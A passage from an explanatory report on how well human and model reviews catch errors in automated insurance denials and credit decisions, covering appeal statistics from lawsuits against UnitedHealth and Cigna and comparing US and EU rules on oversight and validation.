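*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026, for the plaintiffs to ask for class-action status and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the request came too late. It also sets out the plaintiffs' theory that members overpaid for their insurance because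 they didn't get the promised review. On that theory, a member could have lost money even if a proper review would have led to the same denial.

### Appeals as a second review

An appeal gives a denied claim another review, often with more evidence. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the same 0.2% from the complaint against Cigna. At least one lawyer works for the plaintiffs in both cases, so the matching figures may come from a single estimate.

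Potter points out that the 90% covers only denials that someone challenged, though many people have repeated it as the tool's "error rate". Potter reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization, or approval before treatment, in 2023 and denied 3.2 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These figures include requests that no software had assessed.

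To see how little such numbers reveal about the other denials, suppose patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 80 of the appeals. If every denial that nobody appealed was right, 80 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 8%. If every one of them was wrong, the total is 980, or 98%. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share v of their appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between

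av and 1 − a(1 − v)

| | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10% | 80% | 8% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% to 97.6% |
| Allegations about nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Patients may appeal mainly when their doctor thinks they have a strong case, in which case the reversal rate would overstate the share of all denials that are wrong. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of their denials may be the most clearly wrong.

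Even the lower limit may be too high, because some reversals may not correct an error. A patient's condition may have worsened after a denial that was right at the time, or the insurer may have paid a small claim to avoid the cost of arguing. If 20 of the 80 reversals in the example happened for such reasons, the lower limit falls to 6%. The upper limit can be too low, because whoever hears the appeal may apply the same mistaken guideline as the original reviewer. Appeals also don't reveal claims that the insurer paid but should have refused, since no patient will complain about those.

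Still, the 2023 figures imply more than 300,000 reversals in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a thorough first review. Unless most of those patients had become sicker or the insurers had given in, the original reviewers either lacked information that someone could have obtained or had it and didn't use it. Comparing the file at the time of the denial with the file on appeal would show which.

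An insurer could narrow the range by sampling the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 300 of them at random, mixes them with approved cases, and gives the full medical records to doctors who don't know what the software or the first reviewer decided. The approved cases keep the doctors from assuming that every case was denied. If the doctors would have approved 60 of the 300, about 180 of the 900 unappealed denials in the example were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives 260, or 26% of all denials, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

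## What regulators require of the checker

An insurer that ran such a sample would learn how often its doctors miss errors, but regulators rarely ask for anything like it. A rule can cover whether anyone must check the primary model's decisions, how independent that checker must be, and whether the firm needs evidence that the checker catches errors. Most US and European rules require or recommend some kind of check, and several deal with independence, but hardly any cover evidence that the check works.

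### US banks after SR 11-7

For 15 years, US banks built their checks around guidance called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, but not fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A default score is therefore a model, but a rule to refuse anyone with less than a year in their job probably isn't, even if a bank uses it to decide thousands of applications.

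The main safeguard is "effective challenge", in which reviewers examine a model critically and get the bank to change it where necessary. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. An analyst who suspects that a credit model misjudges parents on leave, for example, must be able to demonstrate the problem, have no stake in the model's launch, and have the authority to delay it.

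The checks recommended in SR 26-2 apply to the model as a whole, so a bank could follow every recommendation without anyone rechecking a single application.

The agencies mention comparing a model with other models as a practical way to assess it when its theory is hard to evaluate, but they don't specify how the other models should differ. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), SR 11-7 had more detail on these comparisons and on analyzing overrides. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks can still analyze their overrides for signs that a model is missing an input.

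The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes. It says the right approach depends on what data the bank has, but it doesn't discuss refused applicants, and the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

SR 26-2 comes closest to the problem of shared errors in its discussion of aggregate risk. The agencies advise banks to consider whether several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, because one fault could affect them all. A bank whose card, car loan and mortgage models all use the same bureau score has this risk.

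The same reasoning applies to a primary model and the second model that checks it, although the agencies don't make that connection. A bank could look for this risk by listing the data sources, training labels and vendors the two models share, but it would still need reference decisions to measure how correlated their errors are.

The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". SR 11-7 had discussed independence at length, covering separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers (Orrick). It called for different people to build and validate a model, but not for evidence that the two groups made different mistakes.

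Supervisors also can't criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner can't criticize a bank just because it never compared its credit model with another. If that omission helped produce reckless lending, the examiner could criticize the lending and the weak controls behind it.

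The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from a threshold of $1 billion. Smaller banks with many complex models may still find it relevant. Banks that buy their models should validate them too, although a vendor may not share its code or data.

### What has followed on AI models

SR 26-2 applies to ordinary machine learning, such as a credit model built from decision trees. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. If a bank uses a language model to summarize a small business's accounts and a tree-based model to score the business, the guidance covers only the scoring model, even though an error in the summary can also lead to a wrong decision. The agencies leave banks to choose controls for excluded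 systems under their general risk management.

In April the agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) notes that such a request imposes no rules. By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, had AI agents in their cyber defenses and could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions concern security and financial stability much more than wrongly refused loans.

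State supervisors have gone further in telling examiners what to ask. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the supervisors' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them well below the $30 billion threshold.

The OCC followed with its own framework for examiners on November 4, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, taken from a recent executive order. The framework explicitly covers credit decisions but applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 still covers other systems.

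Under the framework, a bank could tighten its controls as the possible harm from a failure grows, adding human oversight and independent validation for the most consequential uses. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by their consequences rather than their sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, then had a person review, edit and approve it, which would count as "in the loop" control.

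These definitions describe when a person acts and with what authority. A reviewer who approves each refusal in two seconds could meet the first definition, so an examiner would also need to look at how the reviewer decides. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, and the independence of a bank's validation may vary with the use (Morrison Foerster).

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

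The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people in life and health insurance. These categories don't cover loans to companies or a private insurer's software for refusing claims.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the human oversight requirement, covers how providers design these systems. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

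- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system.

Another article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A front-desk employee who is not allowed to change a red or green decision would be unlikely to meet that standard alone.

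Article 14 lets reviewers override the system, but it doesn't require them to re-decide any particular share of cases. It also treats over-reliance mainly as a matter of awareness. The Joint Research Centre experiment described earlier suggests that awareness may not be enough, since professionals who knew that a model used gender and nationality followed it as often as they followed the fair one. A lender could go beyond the article by running the hidden-score test from the previous section.

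The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Before a firm acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This requirement doesn't cover refused loans. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake, and the article doesn't require the firm to measure how often they do.

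An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for credit and insurance uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards as one source of difficulty. These standards are supposed to give providers practical ways to comply. Until they exist, a lender has little official guidance on what would show that its human oversight is effective.

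### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to automated credit decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

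A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision.

The court ruled that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank often couldn't explain how the bureau had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

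This is close to this report's definition of a primary model. It also makes override rates relevant legal evidence. If a bank's loan officers approve only one in 100 applicants with low scores, the bank probably draws strongly on the score. If they approve 30 in 100, the answer is less clear, and the court set no threshold.

But override rates are a poor measure of review quality, as the earlier examples showed. A bank could raise its rate by telling officers to override more often, whether or not they had a reason.

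The right to human intervention works best when the applicant can supply something the model lacked, such as a letter stating when full pay resumes. But a reviewer at the bureau may see only the bureau's own records, and so could repeat the score's mistake. As with insurance appeals, reviews done only on request can't establish the overall error rate.

The Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among member states left this change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

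### Insurance supervisors

An August 2025 opinion from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, is the main European guidance for insurance uses that the AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, such as car insurance pricing and claims handling. EIOPA asks national supervisors to expect data controls, records, explanations and human oversight in proportion to the risk of each use. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no obligations. It therefore gives an insurer a reason to have a person oversee automated claim refusals, but doesn't specify how many refusals that person should re-examine.

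In the United States, states regulate most insurance. Their regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have issued versions of it. In the bulletin, regulators ask insurers for a written program to govern AI and encourage them to test their models for errors and bias. The program should address the independence of decision-makers and of the "lines of defense", the separate layers of staff who control and audit a system.

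Here again, regulators ask whether the teams are separate but not whether they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer's underwriting team, risk team and auditors all treat an applicant's prescription history as complete. Even if none of them reports to another, all three could approve a policy for someone whose cash purchase of a heart drug is missing from that history. Checking a blood test or a doctor's record would be a better safeguard than adding a fourth team that reviews the same file.

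In 2025 the NAIC drafted an evaluation tool to give examiners a common set of questions. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data that go into them. Examiners can learn from the answers that a claims system has no reviewer, or that two systems share a vendor. But they need results from cases with known answers to find out whether the reviewer catches errors.

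A 2021 Colorado law required the state's insurance commissioner to write rules against unfair discrimination from insurers' use of models and outside consumer data. The first rule took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and since October 2025 it has also covered car and health insurers. Insurers must test for unfair discrimination and document how they test, what they find and how they respond.

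A draft rule that Colorado published in 2023 proposes a more exact test for life insurance. The insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups after allowing for certain legitimate factors. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals would lead to further tests of the data behind it.

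This approach measures results, which is an advantage over checking an organization chart, but it is narrower than an audit of errors. If a model wrongly refuses 10% of the deserving applicants in every group, the approval rates may show no gap between groups. The federal examiners' questions about fair lending, discussed earlier, have a similar limit.

### Laws that require a clinician

Several states now require a clinician to make the final decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves these decisions for a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. That person must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Software used in these decisions may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

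Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

These laws target the weaknesses alleged in the cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would not be reviewing them individually. California's requirement may matter more, because a doctor who reads the medical history has information that a comparison of billing codes leaves out. But a doctor under a quota may still skim the history and follow the software, and the insurer could have trouble showing otherwise even with a signature on every denial.

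California also requires insurers to review their software's performance and outcomes periodically. Neither state's law specifically requires a similar test of the doctors, such as the blind re-review of denials described earlier. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, so many workers don't have these protections.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Must there be a check? | How independent? | Evidence that the checker catches errors? |
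|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Recommends expert challenge of models, not of each decision | Enough to stay objective | None specified |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Suggests human control in proportion to the stakes | Varies with the use | Suggests testing in proportion to the stakes |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | People must be able to oversee and override | No separate team required for credit or insurance | Oversight must be effective, but there is no set measure |
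| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request for some automated decisions | A person must intervene | None specified |
| EIOPA opinion | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Varies with the use | No set measure |
| NAIC model bulletin | Expects governance and controls | Program should address separate lines of defense | Encourages tests of models, not of reviewers |
| Colorado insurance rule | Requires tests for unfair discrimination | Insurer may test itself | Tests the effects of models, not reviewers |
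| California and Arizona laws | Clinician decides medical denials | Arizona requires independent judgment | None for the clinician |

Fannie Mae's random re-reviews of closed mortgages and the federal rule on automated home valuations, both described earlier, come closer to requiring evidence. Fannie Mae asks for a defect rate as well as a separate reviewer, perhaps because it can lose money when a lender's checks fail.

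### Flexible principles or prescribed independence

Supporters of flexible principles can cite complaints, reported by Orrick, that examiners and banks treated the old guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. A bank with only two people who understand its credit model can't easily create a separate validation department. It might benefit more from spending the same money on payroll records, which could expose errors that both people would otherwise miss.

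Fixed rules can also discourage useful models or go out of date. A lender that keeps a crude scorecard to avoid paperwork may refuse people whom a better model would approve. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* credits SR 26-2 with recognizing "the risk of not using models" and suggests that the agencies left out generative AI because no fixed framework could keep up with it.

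The argument for requiring validators to be independent is mainly about incentives. A validator whose bonus depends on launching a model has a reason to overlook its faults, much as the auto lender's commissions gave its underwriters a reason to approve risky loans. Examiners can check a reporting line or a pay policy fairly quickly, but rigor is harder to judge from outside. Under SR 26-2, a bank also faces no criticism merely for falling short of the guidance.

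Critics also think the agencies have left too much to banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, though mainly because of AI-related security risks.

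The agencies are right that a separate department doesn't guarantee a good review, as the evidence on shared errors suggests. But in SR 26-2 they relax the expectations about structure without asking banks for better evidence. The incentives that justified separation remain, so large banks should probably keep it. Regulators could also add a direct test of the checker.

Such a test can be inexpensive. A bank could plant one error in each of 100 old files, mix them with 400 sound files, and give all 500 to its reviewers. At 15 minutes a file, the review would take 125 hours. If the reviewers caught 40 of the 100 errors, the bank could estimate that they catch roughly 30% to 50% of errors of those kinds. Running the same files through a second model would cost almost nothing and would show which errors both the model and the reviewers missed.

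Regulators could also ask a large bank for reference decisions on a random sample, since planted errors can't replace such a sample. This would be too much for many small banks, because with a 1% error rate, measuring the share of errors caught to about the same precision would take roughly 9,000 reference decisions. This is a strong argument for the flexible approach, which would let a regulator require the planted-error test of every bank and the random sample only of banks with enough applications to make it useful.
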